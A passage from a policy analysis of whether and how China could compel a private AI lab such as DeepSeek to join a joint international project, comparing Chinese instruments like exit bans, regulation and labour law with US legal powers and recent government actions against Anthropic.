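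The reports are still credible because they describe an extension of existing state practice. Herald Economy notes that university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms have needed approval to travel for years. The rare-earth industry offers an even closer parallel. Asia Times lists new controls on key staff that authorities in parts of China tried out after many senior executives of state-owned producers resigned in 2025. Employees had to tell their Party organisation in advance if their children planned to study abroad, and relatives of core personnel had to apply well before travelling. Key staff also could not work for similar companies overseas for three years after leaving.

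Officials may care about families because relatives abroad make it easier for someone to leave permanently or to receive money secretly. The Ministry of State Security has publicised the case of a rare-earth manager surnamed Cheng who received 11.5 years in prison for leaking state secrets to an employee of a foreign metals company. Cheng had accepted about $510,000, which paid for his wife and daughter to live overseas.

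### How many people cannot leave

China publishes no total for exit bans, so every available figure is partial.

| Figure | How its compilers reached it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as many court cases mentioning exit bans in 2022 as in 2016 | Reuters searched the Supreme People's Court's online database | The courts do not publish every case, and a mention is not always a new ban |
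| Tens of thousands of Chinese citizens under a ban at any one time | Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, estimated this in 2023 from incomplete information | No official total to check it against |
| 128 foreigners banned between 1995 and 2019 | The American scholars Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen collected known cases | Leaves out people who kept quiet |

Most of the cases Reuters found were civil, so its figure mainly reflects disputes over matters such as debt. The figure is good evidence that courts are using exit bans more often, though some of the increase could come from courts putting more decisions online.

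Of the foreigners counted, 44 were Canadian and 29 were American, together 57% of the total and far more than their share of the foreigners living in China. Cases involving Canadians and Americans probably attracted more attention in English, so the count almost certainly leaves out many people from other countries.

These figures don't cover passport custody or travel approval, and they don't separate AI staff from everyone else, so the number of restricted AI researchers could be a few dozen or several thousand.

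### Whether the limits push researchers to leave

According to Newtalk, Bloomberg warned that the limits could make some engineers decide early in their careers whether to work in sensitive fields in China or go abroad. heise online suggested that the limits could have the opposite of their intended effect. Because officials restrict people once they become important, an ambitious researcher who may want to work abroad has a reason to leave before that happens. The limits also cover families, which makes the choice harder for anyone with a spouse who travels for work or a child who hopes to study overseas.

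The limits could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad, such as doctoral students in the United States, from returning to work in Chinese labs. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's research papers found that more than half of the authors had trained and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek could probably manage without the researchers who had American experience.

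No figures yet show that researchers are leaving earlier. The wider limits are only months old, and people take longer than that to finish a degree, find a job and get a visa. Many would stay anyway because of family, high pay or interesting work at Chinese labs. The argument is plausible, but nobody can yet tell whether the limits will drive away more talent than they keep.

Beijing could respond by restricting junior researchers too. That would stop some of them from leaving, but students would then have to decide before joining a lab whether to leave China.

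### Staffing a joint project

If Beijing decided to transfer DeepSeek to a joint project, it could quietly use exit bans and travel approval to keep the main researchers in the country before announcing the transfer.

If the project were in China, the researchers would not need permission to leave, but foreign governments would worry about their own staff. Chinese law also allows exit bans on foreigners, for example in criminal cases. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended travel to China after the authorities stopped one of its bankers, Chenyue Mao, from leaving. American AI researchers would have much more reason than bankers to stay away, because they know their labs' secrets.

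For a project in another country, such as Singapore, Beijing would have to let the researchers leave China. This would be fairly easy legally, because the approval requirement seems to come from unpublished instructions, so officials could grant permission without changing any law, and an authorised transfer of knowledge would not violate Order No. 841. But the leadership would have to bind every agency, since, as Song and Guan point out, an employer's approval does not prevent another authority from imposing an exit ban.

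China already sends scientists to ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, whose members include the United States, Russia and the European Union. It could send AI researchers to a project abroad in a similar way, for a fixed term and with a list of what they may share. But these are the people it now tries hardest to keep at home. Beijing has spent the past two years trying to keep AI researchers away from Americans, which it has not done with fusion scientists.

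Even if China let researchers join a project abroad, it would keep some control over them. It could approve a researcher's posting but not the family's, which would give the researcher a strong reason to return and perhaps an equally strong one to refuse the job. A researcher who came home for the New Year holiday might also not get permission to leave again. If officials decided that the researcher had illegally shared too much abroad, Order No. 841 would let them impose an exit ban of up to three years, starting on the day of return. The project's other members could therefore lose a Chinese colleague at any holiday and would have to plan their work so that no single absence could stop it.

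## What handing over one lab would take

Suppose China and the United States have agreed to run a joint project in Singapore, and China has promised to contribute DeepSeek's unreleased models, computers and best researchers. DeepSeek would be the easiest leading lab to hand over, because it is a Chinese company without an offshore parent and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls nearly all the votes. Beijing could stop DeepSeek's researchers from leaving China while it prepared the transfer, but the transfer itself would need the cooperation of many people.

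### What the state already organises

No private frontier lab appears to have become part of a state programme, so officials would have no example to follow. But they do have experience of organising research around the labs. Xi Jinping has revived the "whole-of-nation" approach, in which the state brings companies, universities and institutes together to work on a problem the leadership has chosen. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the German think tank MERICS, gives several examples. In July 2023, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and three other companies were assigned to develop national standards for large language models under the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, provided computing infrastructure for Huawei's PanGu models.

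The state also pools computing power. The NDRC launched a national computing network in 2021, and Peng Cheng and Huawei are building part of it, called China Computing Net, which would supply computing power like a utility supplies electricity. MERICS warned that rivalry between agencies could waste much of the money. Even if the network works well, the companies that use it remain separate and keep competing.

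The state has founded its own institutes for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city and two national ministries, and works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) cites BIGAI as evidence that AGI is now a top state priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued the opposite in The Wire China that year, having seen no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Although they disagree about what Beijing wants, Johnson doesn't describe a merger of labs either. In Johnson's account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba develop the models.

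Some Chinese scientists want the state to do more. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and member of a national political advisory body, complained that competition among a hundred models had scattered the country's computing power. He called for state-led teams like those that built China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. Unlike DeepSeek's scientists, however, the scientists on those teams already worked for the state.

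### The decision in Beijing

The Politburo Standing Committee would make the decision, and a Party body such as the Central Science and Technology Commission would probably coordinate the ministries. Government representatives would sign the treaty with the United States, and the legislature's Standing Committee would have to approve it.

The treaty would commit the Chinese state but not DeepSeek, so the state would then have to get the company to carry it out. Officials would want to keep the plan secret until then.

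### Persuading Liang

A senior official would then meet Liang, probably without putting anything in writing. Liang's aims are unusually well documented because minutes of a four-hour meeting with investors leaked in July 2026. Liang has not confirmed the minutes, but *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused its next funding round after the leak and that Liang was frustrated, which suggests that the minutes are largely genuine.

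If the joint project shared the American labs' data and chips, it might bring Liang closer to AGI than he could get alone. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected answers, he attributes much of the gap with American labs to their head start in collecting high-quality labelled data. He says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data.

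Liang would also have strong reasons to refuse. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes from the minutes that he expects future AI systems to be open, whereas a project meant to control advanced AI would probably keep its models secret. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting, so an appeal to safety might not move him. He was willing to put off a large investment because someone had broken his trust.

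If Liang refused, regulators could delay DeepSeek's stock market listing, widen the data inquiry that began in September or bar him from leaving China. He might well sign eventually, but it could take a long time, since Jack Ma took more than two years to give up control of Ant. The legislature could also pass a law to take the company, but that would show the United States that its new partner had been forced to join.

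### A sale or a service contract

If Liang agreed to sell, he would sign a share transfer agreement, most likely with a new state-owned company. Unless DeepSeek's charter provides otherwise, the Company Law would require him to tell the other shareholders the price and terms, and they would have 30 days to buy the shares on the same terms. The national AI fund is one of these shareholders and would presumably do as Beijing wished. Liang's own company makes the decisions for the two investor partnerships.

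After the sale, the state could appoint DeepSeek's managers and instruct them to work with the project. But it would have to pay roughly CNY 415 billion for Liang's shares at the November valuation, and the researchers would in effect have a new employer.

A service contract would be cheaper and quicker. DeepSeek's statutory representative would sign it with the project, or with a state company acting for China. DeepSeek would license its models, lend its researchers and stop training its own frontier models, for a fee and perhaps a share of the project's income. Liang would still own the company. Forethought's plan to hire existing companies to build AGI would work similarly.

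The contract's weakness is enforcement. A court could order DeepSeek to deliver the files or pay damages if it withheld a model. But it could do very little if the researchers worked badly, because Article 580 of the Civil Code rules out enforcing duties that are unsuited to compulsion, of which personal work is the standard example.

### Permission to export

The transfer would need approval from MOFCOM and probably the CAC, and also from the NDRC if the project bought control of DeepSeek. MOFCOM's role may soon grow. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including AI agents, computing clusters and the large language models missing from its July 2025 list, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

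An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the proposed controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes its assurance that companies can continue business "as usual". Nothing in these reports suggests that the registration covers unreleased models or training code, which would be most valuable to the joint project.

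The exporter normally has to apply for an export licence. If Liang refused to apply, MOFCOM would have nothing to approve, even if the leadership wanted the transfer. Officials would first have to persuade Liang to apply or replace DeepSeek's managers.

### Copying the weights and code

Much of what DeepSeek has made is already public. It has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have also published the weights of many of their models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global AI competition. But ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models private, and Alibaba does the same with some of its largest Qwen models.

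| Part of DeepSeek's work | Public? | Value to a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of released models | Yes | Low, since anyone can download them |
| Research papers and some software | Yes | Useful background |
| Weights of unreleased models | No | High, until a better model appears |
| Training data, including labelled examples | No | High, because the data took skilled people a long time to make |
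| Full training code and records of failed experiments | No | High for researchers who want to build the next model |

This may change, because officials have not settled how open the labs should be. In July 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu met with the authorities about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In a speech later that month, Xi called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that Beijing wants both but has not decided how to balance them.

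Even a very large model fits on a single hard drive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes. DeepSeek's engineers would make the copies, and Chinese officials would probably supervise.

Checking that the project had received everything would be much harder. American engineers could compare the copied model's answers with those of DeepSeek's public service, but this would not reveal a better model that DeepSeek had withheld. To find one, they would need to see which training runs had used DeepSeek's chips and what each had produced. An engineer who disliked the transfer could also hand over code that was complete but badly documented, and others might need months to get it working.

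### Access to the computers

DeepSeek uses both Huawei and Nvidia chips. In the leaked minutes, Liang said Huawei had allocated it about 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference (running a finished model to answer users), but he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips when training a frontier model. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

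DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, as TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported. By Cunningham's ratios, they would match this many Nvidia chips:

Inference: 160,000 / 4 = 40,000

Training: 160,000 / 10 to 160,000 / 8 = 16,000 to 20,000

The chips are mainly for inference, and Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them all, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

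Even China's biggest AI data centres are small next to the largest American one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power supply from its rooftop cooling equipment, then calculated that it could run about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The estimate is uncertain, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2.

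A joint project with the United States would therefore gain little from DeepSeek's computers, but it might still want to control them so that nobody could use them to train a rival model. Beijing could arrange this fairly easily by having DeepSeek sign a lease or let inspectors in. If DeepSeek refused, local officials could delay the new data centre's permits or electricity, and Huawei could send its chips elsewhere. Beijing also decides which foreign chips a lab may import. Egypt Independent, citing Reuters, reported that Beijing had given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional approval to buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips.

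Inspections could embarrass DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably chips that American export rules keep out of China. He would want the US government to promise not to seize them or prosecute anyone.

Chinese officials cannot requisition computing power that a lab rents abroad. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American rules do not cap how much Chinese customers may rent through the cloud, and no public data show how much they use. A lab could transfer its rental contracts to the project if the cloud companies agreed. The United States could also cut off the lab's access, which Beijing cannot do.

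### Sending the researchers

DeepSeek's employment contracts would stay in force after a sale, because Article 33 of the Labour Contract Law preserves contracts when a company's investors or statutory representative change. But every contract must state the place of work, and changing it takes the written agreement of both sides. DeepSeek and the project could sign a secondment agreement for a hundred researchers, but each researcher would still have to agree to move to Singapore, and officials would then have to let them leave China.

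Researchers who did not want to go could resign without giving a reason. Article 37 requires only 30 days' written notice, or three days' notice during probation. The employer cannot refuse, and the contract can set a financial penalty for leaving only if the employee leaves early after the company has paid for special training or breaks a non-compete clause.

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor or starting a competing business. The law allows it only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and for at most two years after they leave. The company has to pay them every month in return. If the contract sets no amount, the courts' usual minimum is 30% of the employee's average pay over the previous year. For an engineer who earned CNY 100,000 a month, two years would cost DeepSeek:

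30% × CNY 100,000 × 24 = CNY 720,000

DeepSeek could easily afford this compensation for all its researchers. But a non-compete clause would only keep them from working for Alibaba or ByteDance, not make them work for the joint project. An engineer with savings might choose to take the two years off with pay. The clause would also be hard to enforce against someone who reached California, where the law voids most non-compete clauses.

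Non-compete clauses could even help Liang resist. If he refused to cooperate and the project hired his researchers directly, DeepSeek could sue them. Beijing would then have to press Liang to release them or ask the courts not to enforce the clauses.

Officials could limit resignations by classifying DeepSeek's research as a state secret. People who leave secret work may not freely take another job or travel abroad during a cooling-off period. But classifying the research would make it awkward to share with Americans.

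According to ChinaTalk's account of the minutes, DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and can spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves. A treaty organisation with guards, access rules and members who distrust one another would find it hard to offer the same freedom. High pay and the chance to use far more chips would help make up for this. The best approach would probably be to send a small group of volunteers for a year or two, with Liang's public support and a right to return to their old jobs.

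### Alibaba's Qwen team and ByteDance

The Qwen team is part of Alibaba and has no shares of its own that the state could buy. Alibaba would first have to move the staff, models and some computers into a new company, or sign a service contract for the whole team. Alibaba's board would have to approve the plan and tell shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, so the plan would be very difficult to keep secret.

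Each engineer could also choose not to move with the team. If Alibaba legally divided one of its Chinese companies in two, employment contracts could pass to the new company automatically. If it set up a new subsidiary instead, each engineer would have to sign a new contract, and some might leave rather than sign. *AI Markets & Gaming*, a news digest, reported that one of the team's leaders, Alibaba's AI chief Junyang Lin, had already resigned.

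Alibaba's managers have many other businesses to protect, so they would probably give in to pressure from Beijing sooner than Liang would. They could also hand over Qwen without losing the rest of the company. But the United States might object to Alibaba as a partner. WireScreen notes that the Defense Department added the company to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

ByteDance would be even harder to hand over. It has not published its main models, so the project could get a copy only from ByteDance. Much of its business is abroad, where Chinese officials have less power over its computers and staff. Global investors own most of the Cayman parent and would want compensation. After its long fight over TikTok, Congress would be very suspicious of any project with ByteDance engineers in it.

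A service contract would therefore suit all three companies better than a sale, and at Alibaba and ByteDance it may be the only practical choice.

### What each instrument can reach

The ratings in this table assume that DeepSeek is solvent and Liang resists. "Compel" means officials could get that part of the lab without consent, and "induce" means they could only penalize refusal or reward agreement.

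| Instrument | Ownership | Staff | Weights and code | Computers | Willing work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special management share | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | A veto can block a transfer but cannot start one |
| Party organisation | Cannot reach | Induce | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Induce | Members must accept assignments, but they can leave the Party |
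| Security laws | Induce | Induce | Compel | Induce | Cannot reach | Officers can copy files for intelligence work, but this would hardly cover a project with the United States |
| Expropriation under a new statute | Compel | Cannot reach | Compel | Compel | Cannot reach | The state could take property, but employees could still resign |
| Defence mobilisation | Cannot reach | Compel | Compel | Compel | Cannot reach | Officials can assign people, requisition machines and demand priority use of technology, but only for defence |
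| Regulatory takeover under a new statute | Cannot reach | Induce | Compel | Compel | Cannot reach | A state manager could run the lab, but the owners would keep their shares at first |
| Penalties and licences | Induce | Cannot reach | Induce | Induce | Cannot reach | Regulators can put pressure on Liang but have little hold over individual engineers |
| Approval of cross-border deals | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Induce | Cannot reach | Officials can permit or stop a transfer, and can reward a lab with imported chips |
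| Exit bans and travel approval | Induce | Compel | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Officials can keep people in China but cannot make them work or move to Singapore |

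## Whether Beijing could deliver its labs more easily than a democracy

Beijing could probably compel a lab to hand itself over faster than Washington could. It would have little or no advantage in the quality of the lab it delivered, and it would struggle more than a democracy to convince the other members that they had received everything.

### The case for Beijing

If the Politburo Standing Committee decided to hand over a lab, no opposition party could block the decision and courts would be unlikely to overturn it. An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, or a majority in both houses of Congress to pass an ordinary law, and the company could still sue.

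Chinese officials can also combine inquiries, listing delays and exit bans in the same week.

Most founders probably expect to comply with the state in the end. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng described how the Chinese state controls companies it does not own. They found that 95 of the 100 largest private companies, and eight of the ten largest internet companies, had founders or controllers who were current or former members of official bodies such as people's congresses and political advisory conferences. Large firms depend on officials for licences, loans and protection from competitors, so they tend to carry out state policy whoever owns the shares.

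Milhaupt and Zheng concluded that the state has more control over private companies than its shareholdings suggest, but less over state-owned ones. If so, buying DeepSeek would not guarantee that officials could control what it did. Companies also influence the state, because they grow by winning over officials. A founder with a seat in a people's congress has close ties to the state, but may use them to help the company as much as to serve the state.

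The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argued in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021) that the Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic growth. Leaders with these priorities might accept the damage that seizing a lab would do to business confidence, as they accepted heavy losses during the technology crackdown. But they would also be reluctant to share a technology they thought their survival depended on.

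### Rival ministries and provinces

Scholars of Chinese politics have long doubted that orders from the top are carried out smoothly. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam, in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They found that authority below the top leaders was split among many bodies. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order, and projects advance through bargaining. Officials who dislike a project can delay it for years without openly opposing it. Andrew Mertha's 2009 article on "fragmented authoritarianism" showed that journalists and campaigners could also join the bargaining and had helped stop or delay several dams.

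AI policy has had similar rivalries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the science ministry led after 2017, the CAC dominated from 2020, and the NDRC began to challenge it in 2023. Agencies have good reason to compete, because an agency's rank on a major regulation affects its budget and its officials' careers. Handing over a lab would need approval from several agencies, and Zhejiang's government would want something in return for losing the province's best-known start-up.

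This research mostly describes China before Xi Jinping, who has since shifted a lot of power to Party commissions that can overrule ministries. Fragmentation would therefore probably not stop a single order that Xi was watching. It would cause more trouble in the following years, when the project needed visas, electricity and new data from officials whose superiors had moved on to other matters.

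### Steering and seizure

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, compares the two governments. It treats seizing a company as the most extreme in a range of controls over who holds a model, who may release it and who decides how to use it.

The essay predicts that Washington will move along this range in stages. The government would first demand information about models and computing clusters, then require its approval for some releases, and later bring labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. It would consider a takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The labs would stay private but come to resemble defence contractors.

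For China, the essay prefers the term "state steering". Officials can already direct labs through licences, procurement, computing power and informal guidance, so they have less need to seize one. They might go further in any of these situations:

- An indispensable lab resisted official guidance.
- A model caused a serious security or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis broke out, for example over Taiwan.
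- American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China depended on private firms whose interests differed from the state's.
- Chinese labs came to rely on foreign computing power or capital in ways Beijing would not accept.

Even then, according to the essay, tighter licensing and compulsory government access would probably come before any expropriation. In all five situations, Beijing would be taking a lab to gain more control over it, whereas giving one to an international body would reduce Beijing's control.

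The essay also describes a "paradox of control". Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington, but a lab that lost its best researchers or answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind, even with plenty of state computing power. Neither country has taken over a frontier lab, so nobody has tested this. Beijing can stop researchers from leaving for a foreign competitor, and Washington would find it much harder to do this to American citizens. In both countries, though, the quality of a lab's work would depend on its researchers' goodwill.

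### What American law allows

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most US steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers ran the mills for the government. A federal judge ruled against Truman three weeks later. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave the president this power. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike.

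The ruling limits presidents who act alone, but Congress can authorise much more. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that produced it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, though probably not as quickly as China's legislature, which could do so within weeks.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 once let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered the procedure too slow for the steel crisis, and Congress let the power lapse in 1953. Today the act mainly lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other work, and it has no provision for transferring a company's shares. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. President Biden also used the act in 2023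 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. No court has settled whether the government could use a priority order to obtain a model without its developer's usual restrictions.

If the US government takes property, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which usually means market value. This protection is clearer than anything Liang Wenfeng could rely on. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this rule, so a lab could claim compensation for its unreleased weights and training methods. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), it held that a laundry the army had temporarily taken over during the Second World War could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of its plant.

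### Washington against Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

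After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth also designated the company a risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts (Anthropic 2026).

The courts disagreed. In August, Lin struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court had refused to suspend that designation in April. In the passage MeriTalk quotes, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing military AI purchases during a war.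 American judges can therefore be quite deferential when the government invokes national security, though Anthropic got a hearing and won part of its case.

The Commerce Department moved much faster on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable after a trusted partner got around its safeguards, but Anthropic considered the flaw minor.

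Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit model weights well, but doubts that they cover people who only send questions to a model over the internet, since the weights never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter covered foreigners from all countries, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The government eased the order three days later and lifted it on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

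### How wide the gap is in practice

| Government action | Time until it took effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Truman seizes the steel mills, 1952 | Immediate | The Supreme Court ruled against him after 55 days |
| China halts Ant's listing, 2020 | One day after regulators interviewed Jack Ma | Ant restructured its lending |
| Chinese regulators press Ant to reorganise, from 2020 | 26 months until Ma gave up control | Ma kept the same financial interest |
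| The Pentagon demands that Anthropic drop two restrictions, 2026 | No agreement by the deadline | Anthropic sued, with mixed results |
| China orders Meta to give up Manus, 2026 | About four months | Former investors bought the company back |
| The US restricts two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Hours | The government lifted the order after 18 days |

Both governments can stop a company from doing something within a day or so, even when the legal basis is doubtful. In these few prominent recent cases, which don't prove a general rule, both took far longer to change who owned a company or how it behaved, and the Pentagon failed to get what it wanted. A joint project would need the slower kind of change.

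The American government is also gaining influence over its labs. A June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for labs to show officials their new models up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's action against Anthropic turned this into a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. A lab that has seen the government shut off a competitor's best models will probably be more reluctant to refuse a request.

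Beijing's advantage over Washington is therefore smaller in practice than in law, but it is still large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused a demand from the military, and the company sued the government and kept operating, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. No leading Chinese lab is known to have done anything similar. To transfer Anthropic to a joint project against the company's will, Washington would need a new statute, a great deal of money and probably several years of litigation. Beijing would need a statute too, but it could get one quickly and would face much less risk from the courts.

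### Whether partners would believe Beijing

The lack of legal limits on Beijing would help it act quickly but would also make its promises harder to believe. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made a similar argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Lenders distrusted the Crown before 1688 because nobody could stop it from defaulting. After Parliament gained control over royal finances, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Historians still argue about how much of this increase Parliament caused, since England was also at war and needed the money. But the logic applies to Beijing, because courts that could not stop officials from taking DeepSeek in a week would also be unable to stop them from telling another lab to carry on in secret.

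If Beijing handed over DeepSeek alone, other Chinese labs such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot could keep training frontier models openly. Partners who wanted the project to have a monopoly would therefore insist that the treaty cover every leading Chinese lab, and would then worry about hidden ones. Officials could also give a copy of DeepSeek's weights to a state institute with its own computers.

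The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built a very large weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty did not provide for regular inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A Chinese engineer who wanted to expose a hidden AI programme might be under an exit ban and could face prosecution for espionage.

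A democracy can hide a programme too. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, with more than 100,000 workers. But an American lab has foreign investors, employees who can leave the country, competitors who watch it closely, and journalists and members of Congress who would want to reveal a secret project. They make it more likely, though not certain, that partners would discover a breach.

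Washington has a different credibility problem, because its policies can change abruptly. The June order cut off foreign cyber defenders who worked with the United States, and the government reversed it within three weeks. Partners could reasonably fear losing access to a joint project the same way. Forethought's design tries to prevent this by giving the leaders of every founding country a kill switch for the project's data centres, so that the United States could not simply take over once the project had built AGI.

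China would need similar safeguards, along with inspections of its large data centres and chip purchases. Inspectors could count chips and check what the chips were being used to train without trusting a Chinese court. But they would need access to military and other secret sites as well as commercial ones, which neither government would grant easily.

A forced handover could make partners more suspicious. In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai describe foreign governments restricting Chinese companies because they can no longer distinguish the companies from the state. Beijing sees these restrictions as hostile and tightens its control, which worries those governments further. If officials took over DeepSeek within a week to satisfy a treaty, foreign governments would have even less reason to believe that Alibaba or ByteDance was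 independent.

### What Beijing has proposed instead

China already promotes international cooperation on AI, but of a different kind. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good". *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) lists the plan's main subjects as safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in July 2025, along with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

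A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that created the organisation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its headquarters are in Shanghai. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any European Union country.

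Magliveras, a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article (2026). WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None involves developing frontier AI jointly, and no member has to contribute a lab, model weights or computing power. Annual dues follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, which suggests the budget would fund a secretariat, not training runs.

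WAICO could still become more ambitious, since it can encourage joint research, set up subsidiary bodies and accept money from companies. But most of its members have limited AI capabilities, so a frontier project inside WAICO would in practice be a Chinese project with some foreign participants. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin as little more than an arrangement between two states. Basu expects China to use it mainly to build agreement among developing countries before negotiations at the United Nations.

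Observers disagree about how much Beijing wants AGI. Johnson thinks the leadership wants it under its own control, and cites Xi's call in April 2025 for AI hardware and software that is "autonomous and controllable". In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent and that economic growth matters more. ChinaTalk quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, as saying that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition".

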